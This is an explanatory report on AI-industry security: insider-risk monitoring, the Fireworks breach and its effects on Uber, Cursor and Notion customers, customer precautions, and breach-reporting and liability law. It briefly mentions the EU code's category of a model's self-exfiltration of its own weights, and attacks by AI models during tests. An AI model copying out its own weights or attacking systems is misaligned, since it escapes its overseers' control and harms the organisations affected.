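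European data-protection law limits what an employer can do to look for signs of collusion. Gardner and colleagues identify principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that an insider-risk programme may have trouble meeting. Data that the personnel department collected for one purpose, such as recording sick leave, may not be available for another. The programme should collect only the data it needs, and it has to guard against bias in the analysts who read the results.

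The best reply to this objection is that a company can monitor its valuable files more closely than its people. It can record every attempt to read the model weights without reading employees' private messages or asking about their marriages. This would miss unexplained money and most undisclosed contacts, but the evidence for those signs is poor, and it would still pick up the signs most directly connected with a theft.

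Collecting less data about employees also helps security. An extortion gang could use stored screenshots, private messages and notes about employees' debts to threaten the company and to choose whom to bribe. Mercor allegedly lost screenshots of this kind in its breach.

Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, argues that fear-based monitoring has failed to change behaviour, and prefers coaching employees at the moment they do something risky. He has a commercial interest in this view, and coaching can't stop someone who already knows that he is committing a crime. But Gardner and colleagues also recommend treating staff well as a security measure, and report that insiders misbehave less where employees feel that their organisation supports them. This correlation may arise because well-run companies both support their staff and have better security, but supporting employees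 doesn't intrude on their privacy.

#### Discrimination by nationality

Foreign travel appears on both DISA's and CERT's lists of warning signs, and DISA's also includes unreported foreign contacts. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, so a rule based on either sign will mostly affect immigrants and people with relatives abroad.

Nationality is a poor way to identify colluders, even on assumptions that favour it. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 employees have close family abroad and both colluders happen to be among them. The other 1,498 people in that group would be innocent, and only about 0.13 percent of the group would be colluders. If the company looked only at this group, it could also miss a future colluder among the other 3,500 employees.

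Defenders of closer vetting reply that a foreign government can put pressure on an employee through relatives. That danger is real, and it helps explain why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting and travel limits at the security levels designed to stop leading states. The argument is much weaker for crime, because gangs pay whoever has access. Peter Williams was a senior executive at an American defence company when he sold its hacking tools to a Russian broker.

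A rule based on what people can access and what they do would be fairer than one based on where they were born. Everyone who can copy the weights or change the limits on outgoing data would have to declare outside jobs and offers of money from strangers. It would have required Ding to declare his companies without treating other Chinese engineers as suspects. The company should also compare how often its alerts flag people of different backgrounds, because a neutral rule can still affect some groups more than others.

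#### Retaliation against critics

An employee who is about to report their company to a regulator may set off the same alerts as a thief. "Disgruntled" is the second most common behaviour on CERT's list, and a company could apply that word to almost anyone who complains.

Managers can misuse such a system without inventing anything. If they check an innocent critic against 20 independent indicators, each of which wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people, he has about a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once. That would look like evidence against him, although most of his colleagues would also be flagged by the same checks.

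To guard against this, an investigation should start from a recorded alert, and the investigator should have to show that the alert came before anyone suggested the employee's name. Someone outside the critic's chain of command should approve any wider search, and should know about any complaint the critic has made. Investigators should not read messages to regulators or the company's complaints channel unless a lawyer who doesn't report to the managers involved agrees there is a specific reason to do so.

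A real thief could file a complaint to protect himself, but that needn't stop an investigation that starts from an alert about the weights. It would only mean that someone independent has to check the reason for the search. The harder problem is that the company usually chooses and pays that person. A better safeguard would be an outside auditor who later compares the investigations with the list of internal critics, provided that the company lets him see both.

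## What happens to customers when an AI company is breached?

When an AI company is breached, strangers may be able to read its customers' conversations, customers may owe money for computing they never used, and fraudsters may know enough about them to sound convincing. Customers often don't learn of the theft until a week or more after it happens. In October 2026, thieves broke into the inference provider Fireworks and took data belonging to Uber drivers and users of the note-taking app Notion and the code editor Cursor. Most of these people probably didn't know that Fireworks held their data.

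### Two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts and read environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it starts, and they often contain keys and passwords. The intruder reached the variables for evaluation jobs, which customers run to test how well a model performs.

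Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October. In a bulletin on the 9th, it reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, personal information or prompts. In an update a month later, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks added account and billing information to the list of losses, along with secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" for "a limited set of accounts". According to Inc. Russia, the billing data included addresses, invoices and payment history but no card numbers.

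"Incomplete" could mean that the models were only partly trained, or that the thieves got only some of the files. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, calls them "partially created", which suggests partial training. The difference matters to the owners because a partly trained model may already be useful, but one with missing files won't run.

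On 23 October somebody attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used that access to run a program on the machines that exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected this the same day and, as of the 25th, had seen no further successful access to the platform its customers use. UNN reports that the intruder reached tens of thousands of files.

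Greig reports that investigators traced the 6 October attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, whose name hasn't become public. UNN reports that nobody has identified the 24 October attackers. Some accounts attribute both attacks to one gang that wanted to resell access to AI models, but the evidence for that is weaker.

No known group had publicly claimed the theft when Whittaker reported on it in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*. Thieves who resell access have reason to stay silent, because claiming a theft publicly would prompt customers to cancel the stolen keys. Customers therefore can't rely on a gang's leak site to warn them.

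### What Uber and Cursor lost

Uber had set up a cloud storage area specifically for Fireworks' work. Thieves copied images of driver's licences from it, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from the images. Uber has notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

Uber's security team oversaw this storage and had switched on its alerts. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that none went off because the intruder used valid credentials and the route Fireworks normally used to collect data. Uber dates the theft to 7 October, the day after Fireworks noticed the intruder. If both dates are right, Fireworks had discovered the break-in but hadn't yet shut the intruder out when the data was stolen. Uber cut its connections when it heard about the breach on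 9 October, two days after the theft.

Cursor had also given Fireworks a read-only key to some shared storage. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the storage held records of sessions with Cursor's coding assistant, mostly from 2025, and some contained working credentials. The thieves used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, where they found more. On 29 October they used a stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace.

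The extension stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that it was built to give the attackers remote control of each computer, but programming mistakes prevented this on many Windows and Mac machines. The session records came from less than 0.05 percent of Cursor's users, and the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01 percent of its customers. These small shares can be misleading, because a thief may need only one working credential to get further.

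### How Notion's estimate grew

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort conversations with its AI assistant for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives Notion's timeline.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, which at first looks like synthetic test data |
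| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have reached real customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the full set, which includes chats with Notion's assistant |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |
| 11 November | Notion cancels access keys to its own service that it has found in users' messages |

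Synthetic data is data made up for testing. Test data for a chat feature is supposed to resemble real chats, so an investigator who looked at a small sample could easily confuse the two. Estimates are also likely to grow during an investigation, because investigators usually report what they have confirmed so far and then find more. Fireworks' own bulletin followed the same pattern. Customers should read an early "no evidence" as meaning that investigators have found none so far.

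Notion customers' chats appear to have leaked through the attack on Fireworks AI, a cloud company, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which cites TechCrunch. If so, Fireworks told Notion nine days after the theft, and Notion's users heard about it seven days later.

Notion waited three days after the 6 November warning before telling users. It had a reason to wait, since it didn't yet know whose chats had leaked, and a notice to everyone would have alarmed many people who had lost nothing. But users who had pasted passwords into the assistant could have spent those three days replacing them, so a short general notice advising this would probably have been worth the alarm.

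Notion says the breach affected less than 1 percent of its workspaces, while news reports have also put the figure at about 1 percent of users. The share of users affected could be well above or below the share of workspaces, because a workspace can belong to one student or to a company with thousands of staff. Fireworks says only that the October 6 breach affected a "limited number of customer accounts". This is even less informative, because a single Fireworks customer can be a company like Notion, with a very large number of users of its own.

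It is still unclear why Fireworks had the chats. Notion says Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, and Fireworks says its service for running models doesn't store prompts by default. Both statements could be true if somebody had saved the chats outside that service, for the sorting job or for a test.

### Why removing names isn't enough

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the stolen chats don't show who wrote them or which workspace they came from, and they don't include the results of any tools the assistant used. This makes the theft less harmful, but the thieves still have everything the users typed.

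People who ask an assistant to improve a CV usually give it their name, phone number and employer. Other users identify themselves more gradually. Suppose a chat shows that a user works in the 200-person Lisbon office of a company with 10,000 employees. The user later mentions being on the office's 20-person finance team and, in another message, coming back from parental leave last week. Those details probably fit only one person, and any colleague who saw the chat would know who it was.

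A password is of little use to a thief who can't tell which account it opens, but an API key often needs no username, and its format may show which company issued it. Notion could find and cancel its own keys in the stolen messages, but its users had to cancel keys to other companies' services themselves.

### Keys at Braintrust, contact details at Mixpanel

Braintrust makes software for testing and monitoring AI products, and it stores the keys its customers use to call AI models. It learned on 4 May 2026 that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably obtained those keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust emailed customers the next day and advised all of them to replace their keys. Braintrust had confirmed harm to one customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI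 services.

Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust probably held keys for companies such as Dropbox, Stripe and Notion. He called this kind of tool a "credential warehouse". A thief who breaks into one may be able to run up charges at several AI companies without breaking into any of them.

On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for developers, discovered that an intruder had exported a dataset. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI received the dataset on 25 November, announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that those affected included some ChatGPT users who had contacted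 its help centre or logged into the developer site.

| What the thieves got | Where | What the affected person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys to AI services | Braintrust, Fireworks | Cancel them, after which they are worthless |
| Names, email addresses and account identifiers | Mixpanel | Watch for fraud |
| Conversations | Fireworks (Notion's users) | Replace any secrets in them; the rest stays readable |
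| Licence images and dates of birth | Fireworks (Uber's drivers) | Watch for identity fraud, possibly for years |

By this measure Braintrust's customers were in the best position, although the thieves took something they could use immediately.

### The kinds of harm

#### Exposed content

A stolen conversation may reveal an illness, a planned dismissal or an unreleased product. The harm depends on who reads it. A thief looking for API keys may ignore everything else, but if he sells or publishes the files, someone who knows the user may read them. A breach can also cause a business to break its promises of confidentiality to its own clients, for example if a lawyer has pasted a client's contract into an assistant.

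#### Bills run up on stolen keys

LLMjacking can cost a large company up to a million dollars, but individuals lose money too. In October 2026 thieves got into OpenCode, a coding tool that stores its users' keys for several AI companies. Users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Charges of that size may be harder for a freelance programmer to absorb than a six-figure bill would be for a bank.

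Customers have little time to prevent the misuse of stolen keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases that Wiz traced. In both, somebody tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes, and heavy use began four days later in one case and seven in the other. A customer who heard about the theft after 16 days, as Notion's users apparently did, would have been too late to prevent the heavy use in either case.

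#### Targeted fraud

Contact details help criminals write believable emails. Fox News' *Third-party breach exposes ChatGPT account details* points out that a fake billing alert is much harder to dismiss if it quotes the customer's real organisation number. The article overstates the risk when it says such data gives attackers everything they need, because the victim still has to click the link or hand over the password. But OpenAI called the data "limited", a word that fits its sensitivity better than its usefulness to a fraudster.

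Stolen conversations would be even more useful for fraud. Someone who has read a bookkeeper's chats may know which supplier is waiting for payment, how much is due and how the bookkeeper writes to her boss.

#### Extortion of individuals

There appears to be no public case of criminals extorting individual users over stolen AI conversations. Gangs usually pressure companies instead. In August 2025, the group behind the "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters" channel promoted a forum where it planned to post the data of companies that refused to negotiate, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

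Extorting individuals has probably earned too little to justify the work. Suppose a gang has 10,000 chats, and one in 100 is both embarrassing and traceable to a person. If it demands $500 from each of those 100 people and a tenth of them pay, it earns $5,000, but someone has to read all 10,000 chats first. A language model can now do most of that reading cheaply, so the lack of past cases is only a weak reason to expect none in future.

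#### Lost service

Thieves who use up a customer's quota can lock the customer out of its own AI service, as Sysdig's researchers warned in The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). The response to a breach can also interrupt service. Notion switched off Insights while it investigated, and Cursor shut its extension marketplace while rebuilding it. Zeabur, one of at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, announced that it would close because of its breach. Its customers will have to move their applications elsewhere, even if the thieves took nothing from them.

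### What determines the damage

#### How long the company keeps data

A thief with one day of access can copy all the conversations a company has stored, whether it keeps them for 30 days or a year. If it stores nothing, he can read only what passes through while he has access. The Cursor records were mostly from 2025, so many would have been gone by October 2026 if Cursor had deleted them after six months.

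Companies keep data for purposes that customers may also value, such as investigating abuse, fixing faults or showing administrators how staff use the product. Cursor's users could turn on Privacy Mode to stop their data being stored for training, and those who did so lost no session records. A promise not to store prompts is useful only if it covers every copy, including those on development machines and in analytics features.

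#### Whether customers' data is separate

Many customers share the same computers at an AI provider, with software barriers between them. In 2024 researchers at Wiz showed they could get past these barriers at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP and reach other customers' models and data, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The three companies fixed the weaknesses. Giving each customer its own machines is safer but costs more, since machines that one customer leaves idle can't serve another.

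Barriers between customers also offer little protection against a thief who has the provider's credentials, because staff often need access to many accounts. The Fireworks intruder had such credentials. As with source code, credentials that grant less access and expire sooner limit the damage. After a leak of secrets in 2024, Hugging Face moved its users toward access tokens with narrower permissions, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

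#### Who holds the encryption keys

Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the provider holds the key, encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who logs in as the provider, because the system then unscrambles the data automatically. A customer that holds the key can immediately cut off the provider's access, along with any intruder's.

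This protects only stored data, and only once the customer acts. An ordinary inference provider has to decrypt a prompt to answer it, although confidential computing may eventually change that. Uber controlled its storage, but it had given Fireworks standing permission to read the files, and the thief used that permission. Uber could have reduced the loss by removing each licence image as soon as Fireworks had processed it.

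#### How many suppliers see a prompt

A conversation with Notion's assistant could end up at Notion, at Fireworks and on the machines of Fireworks' cloud provider. Other products add a testing tool like Braintrust. If each of five companies had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6 percent. Breaches aren't really independent, since suppliers often rely on the same software and attract the same gangs.

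Sending each supplier less data protects customers more reliably than using fewer suppliers. Mixpanel never received any chats, so the thieves couldn't take them from it. Using fewer suppliers isn't always safer, because a small company that ran its own models to avoid sharing data might have weaker security than Fireworks did.

### What customers can do before a breach

The easiest precaution is to keep passwords and keys out of conversations and support requests. In the Cursor theft, the thieves found credentials in both. Another precaution, for users who don't need the history, is to turn on any setting that stops the product from storing conversations or using them for training.

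A business should give each supplier its own key, so that after a breach it can cancel that key and leave the rest working. If it uses one key everywhere, a breach at any supplier forces it to replace the key in every product at once, and the usage records won't show which supplier lost it. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security-testing company BreachLock, recommends separate keys for each project and spending caps set at the AI provider. He has a commercial interest, but these measures cost little.

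A spending cap of $50 a day limits the loss over a three-day weekend to $150. But when thieves reach the cap, the customer's own product stops working too. For a hobbyist, that is clearly better than a large bill, but a hospital might prefer to pay to keep its product running. Giving each tool its own key and cap makes the choice easier, because only the tool with the stolen key stops working.

Businesses that negotiate contracts can ask for more. In *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, da Costa argues that companies should keep less data, restrict what suppliers can reach and require rapid notice of a breach. Customers can also ask which other companies will receive the data and whether the supplier's promise to delete it covers test copies. A contract can't guarantee any of this, as Notion's experience with Fireworks suggests, but the answers may persuade the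 customer to send less data.

### What customers can do afterwards

A customer's first job is to cancel every key the supplier held, at the company that issued it. Fireworks warns that deleting a key from the breached platform doesn't cancel it. If a customer deleted an OpenAI key from Braintrust's settings page, for example, the thief could still use it until the customer cancelled it at OpenAI.

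Customers should then check their usage records, including very small requests. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A single unexplained request from an unfamiliar address may mean heavy use will start in a few days.

Customers rarely benefit from waiting for the supplier to confirm which keys leaked. If replacing a key costs $200 in engineering time and a thief would run up $50,000 in charges on it, replacing it is worthwhile when the chance that it leaked is above 0.4 percent. Many customers of a breached supplier face a higher risk, and early statements about who is affected are often too optimistic.

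People whose conversations leaked should search them for passwords and first replace those that give the most access, such as one for an email account that can reset all the others. They should also warn anyone whose confidential information they had pasted in. Notion lets owners of affected workspaces share a link for members to download their own transcripts, so users don't have to rely on memory. Anyone who installed version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension from Cursor's marketplace needs to check the computer itself, because changing a password won't remove an attacker's remote access.

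Some announced breaches never happened. In June 2026 somebody offered for sale what they claimed was a large set of Notion's data. *Security update (July '26)* (Pyykonen, 2026) reports that Notion investigated with outside help and found that the material was fabricated. Fraudsters can also use news of a breach, real or invented, to send fake security warnings. A customer who gets such a warning should type in the company's web address rather than follow the link.

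Whether to leave the supplier is harder to judge. Notion, Uber and Cursor all cut connections with Fireworks or moved work away from it, and its two breaches in under three weeks gave them good reason to. Leaving protects future data but does nothing about the copies the thieves already have, and the next supplier may be no more secure. A customer that leaves should make sure the old supplier deletes the customer's data once investigators have kept what they need.

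### What no customer can fix

Customers can't undo the theft of a conversation or make a supplier notice an intruder sooner. Most Fireworks customers had no reason to cancel a key that was working normally until the company warned them.

Individuals have less control than businesses. Someone who pays a few dollars a month for a note-taking app can't negotiate how long its suppliers keep data, and may not be able to find out who those suppliers are. The customer can stop using the app unless an employer requires it.

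A breach can also expose people who aren't customers, and they have the least control over their data. Uber's drivers had to show a licence in order to work, and Uber decided where the image went. If a manager asks an AI assistant to help word a warning to an employee, or a doctor pastes in a patient's notes, the employee or patient never agreed to the service's terms. The AI company notifies the manager or doctor of a breach, and the employee or patient will hear of it only if the manager or doctor tells them.

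## Who must be told, and who pays?

Companies that lose personal data must report it by legal deadlines. Fewer deadlines apply to stolen source code, and American law sets almost none for stolen model weights unless somebody is killed or injured. The owner of the stolen files tends to bear much of the cost, because contracts limit what suppliers owe. People whose data leaked find it hard to prove that the leak harmed them.

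### One breach, three kinds of loss

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an American inference provider discovers that thieves have copied files belonging to a Dutch company with a tax-advice app. The stolen files are the chats of 3,000 users, some of the app's source code, and a checkpoint of an open-weight model that the company had trained further. Such a loss is realistic, since Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) lists some customers' model weights and datasets among the losses at Fireworks.

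| Stolen asset | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chats | The provider | The Dutch company | Without undue delay |
| Chats | The Dutch company | The Dutch data-protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| Chats | The Dutch company | The users, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| Code and checkpoint | The provider, if EU cybersecurity law covers it | A national cybersecurity authority | First warning within 24 hours |
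| Code and checkpoint | The provider | The Dutch company | Whatever their contract requires |

### The chats

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Dutch company is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the chats. The provider is its processor, because it handles them on the company's behalf. Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The controller must report the breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, and must explain any longer delay.

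European regulators treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it. If the provider emails at noon on Tuesday, the Dutch company has until noon on Friday. The provider's delay doesn't count against the company's 72 hours, but users are at risk in the meantime. Longer supply chains add to the delay. If a cloud host takes three days to tell the provider, and the provider takes three more to tell its customer, the 72 hours start six days after the host's discovery.

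The company can file an incomplete first report and add details later. That helps in cases like Notion's, where the stolen data looked at first like test data. The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but the theft of chats about income and debts would hardly qualify for that exception.

Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the users themselves. The company must do so if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. That depends on how sensitive the chats are, how easily a stranger could identify the writers, and what a thief could do with them. The company doesn't have to tell them if the thieves got only encrypted data that they can't read, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, perhaps because nobody can tell who wrote which chat, it can make a public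 announcement instead. Paying the thieves to delete the chats wouldn't remove these duties.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### If the users were American

Every American state has its own breach-notification law, and the one that applies usually depends on where the affected person lives. The biggest difference from the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, is that state laws cover only listed items. These are typically a name together with a social security number, a driver's licence number or bank details, and many states have added medical data, biometric data or passwords. A stolen chat about someone's divorce could therefore require a report in the Netherlands but not in much of the United States.

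California and New York give companies 30 days to tell affected residents, Texas gives 60, and many other states only forbid unreasonable delay. Some states don't require notice if the company concludes the breach is unlikely to cause harm. As in Europe, a supplier generally has to tell the business that owns the data, and that business tells the individuals.

According to Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* (2026), Uber heard about the breach from Fireworks on 9 October, confirmed by 13 October that the intruder had accessed its data, and dated its letters to drivers 10 November. The letters were dated 32 days after the first date and 28 days after the second, so whether a company meets a 30-day deadline can depend on which date counts as the discovery. California allows extra time to work out the scope of a breach, so the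 dates alone don't show that Uber was late.

Suno, which makes an AI music generator, didn't tell its users about its November 2025 breach. The breach became public only in July 2026, when the news site 404 Media reported it. Holt's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (2026) reports that Suno said the incident mainly involved outdated source code and that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". Suno had concluded that privacy law didn't require individual notices. The breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned then found 55,282,226 email addresses in the stolen data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach*. Tens of thousands of purchase records also contained names, addresses and the last four digits of payment cards.

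Suno may have been right about many state laws, which often don't require notice when the stolen data is an email address without a password or part of a card number. Under the GDPR, its European users' email addresses would count as personal data, so Suno would have had to report the breach to a regulator unless it judged that the breach was unlikely to put those users at risk.

Hiding a breach that the law covers can be expensive. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and hid the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation.

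### The source code

No general law in Europe or the United States requires a company to announce that someone has stolen its source code. If the code contains personal data, the rules above apply to that data. If it contains customers' passwords or keys, the company has a strong practical reason to warn those customers, and its contracts may require it to.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Many AI companies are private, so this rule doesn't apply to them.

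The other exception is the EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that covers cloud companies, among others. It generally exempts small cloud companies but probably covers a medium-sized or larger inference provider with European customers. The provider would have to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and deliver a final report about a month after that. The detailed rules for cloud companies count the malicious theft of customers' data as significant, whether or not the data is personal. If the provider in the example is large enough, it would probably have to report the theft of the code, the checkpoint and the chats together. But that report goes to the authority, not the public, and the Dutch company would still rely mainly on its contract to learn that the code had been stolen.

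### The checkpoint

No AI law would require a report about the Dutch company's checkpoint, because the laws that mention weights cover only the most advanced models. Suppose instead the checkpoint belonged to a frontier developer that had placed its model with the provider.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

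New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same reporting trigger as California's law, including the requirement that someone be injured. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) emphasizes the contrast with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline matters little when a theft injures no one and so never has to be reported.

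New York's original rule was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 made unauthorised access to the weights reportable without requiring an injury. It wouldn't have covered every theft, because there also had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. But a gang's theft of a dangerous model could have met that test on the day it happened. Lawmakers replaced the definition with California's in 2026.

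| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Trigger for stolen weights | Theft that results in death or bodily injury | Theft that results in death or bodily injury | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
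| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Does theft alone count? | No | No | Probably |

A theft that wiped $2 billion off a developer's value would not have to be reported because of that loss. Both states do require a report when a catastrophic risk comes true, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage, but the model itself must do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares.

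The injury requirement makes these laws a poor warning system. The developer can't monitor a thief who runs the weights himself, so it may never learn that he used the model to hurt someone. If it does learn, its report comes after harm that an earlier report might have helped prevent. A rule could instead require a report when there is evidence that someone copied the weights out of the protected system. This would still exclude trivial cases of "unauthorised access", such as an employee opening the wrong folder, which could otherwise produce many useless reports.

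The state laws require large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and forbid them from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow those plans. A developer could therefore stay silent about a theft but still be penalized for claiming that its protections had worked. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

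Unless the provider has trained a frontier model itself, neither state law requires it to report the theft to anyone, so the developer has to write that duty into the contract.

#### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making theft itself reportable. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

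The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" among such breaches. The glossary defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The definition doesn't require any further harm.

Theft alone probably counts as a serious incident, though a developer's lawyer could dispute that. The five-day deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, which fits a model that attacks a computer better than one that is stolen. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also takes precedence over the code, and it requires a consequence such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. But if theft alone didn't count, the reference to an unauthorised actor would mean very little.

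#### What Brussels has asked developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and the other covered copyright and training data.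 Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for the second set, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about security.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The requests followed a series of attacks by AI models during tests, not thefts by criminals. A request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a violation. But the question about human risks could cover bribed employees, and a developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. That gives the Commission a way to learn about defences that outsiders normally can't check.

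### Who bears the loss

#### Contracts

Suppliers usually cap what they owe a customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the Dutch company pays the provider €8,000 a month and the breach costs it €1.5 million: €300,000 in compensation to users, €200,000 for lawyers, investigators and notices, and €1 million in lost value because its model is no longer exclusive. With a 12-month cap, the provider would owe at most €96,000.

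Large customers can negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, and many legal systems won't enforce a cap against deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. Providers can reasonably argue that they need caps to keep prices down. One provider may serve 10,000 customers, and it would have to charge much more if it insured each of them against the full value of whatever they uploaded. But a cap also gives the provider less reason to spend money on security, because most of the damage falls on others.

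A contract between two companies can't take away users' rights. Under the GDPR, users can claim compensation from the controller, and from the processor if it breached its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions.

The contract also determines who pays the bills run up with stolen AI keys. Cloud companies' terms generally make customers responsible for what happens on their accounts, although a provider may agree to waive a fraudulent bill. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but there is no equivalent limit for charges made with a stolen AI key.

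#### Insurance

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers, notices and claims by affected people. Many policies exclude the lost value of intellectual property, because it is hard to estimate what a secret was worth before the theft and how much of that value remains. In the example, a policy with a €50,000 deductible might pay €450,000 of the first two costs and nothing for the model. The Dutch company would still be about €950,000 out of pocket after the provider paid its €96,000.

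An insurer may also refuse a claim if the company misdescribed its security when it applied. A company that said it used multifactor login everywhere, for example, could lose its cover if the thieves came in through an account without it.

#### Class actions and proof of harm

Individuals' losses are often too small to justify separate lawsuits, so in the United States lawyers combine their claims in class actions. Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, filed a proposed class action against Fireworks, but not Uber, in a federal court in California on 17 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), he alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage that held drivers' licences.

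These are only allegations, and the facts about who had control look mixed. Uber's security team oversaw the storage, but the intruder used Fireworks' credentials. Komorski gave his licence to Uber rather than Fireworks, so Fireworks may argue that it owed him no duty.

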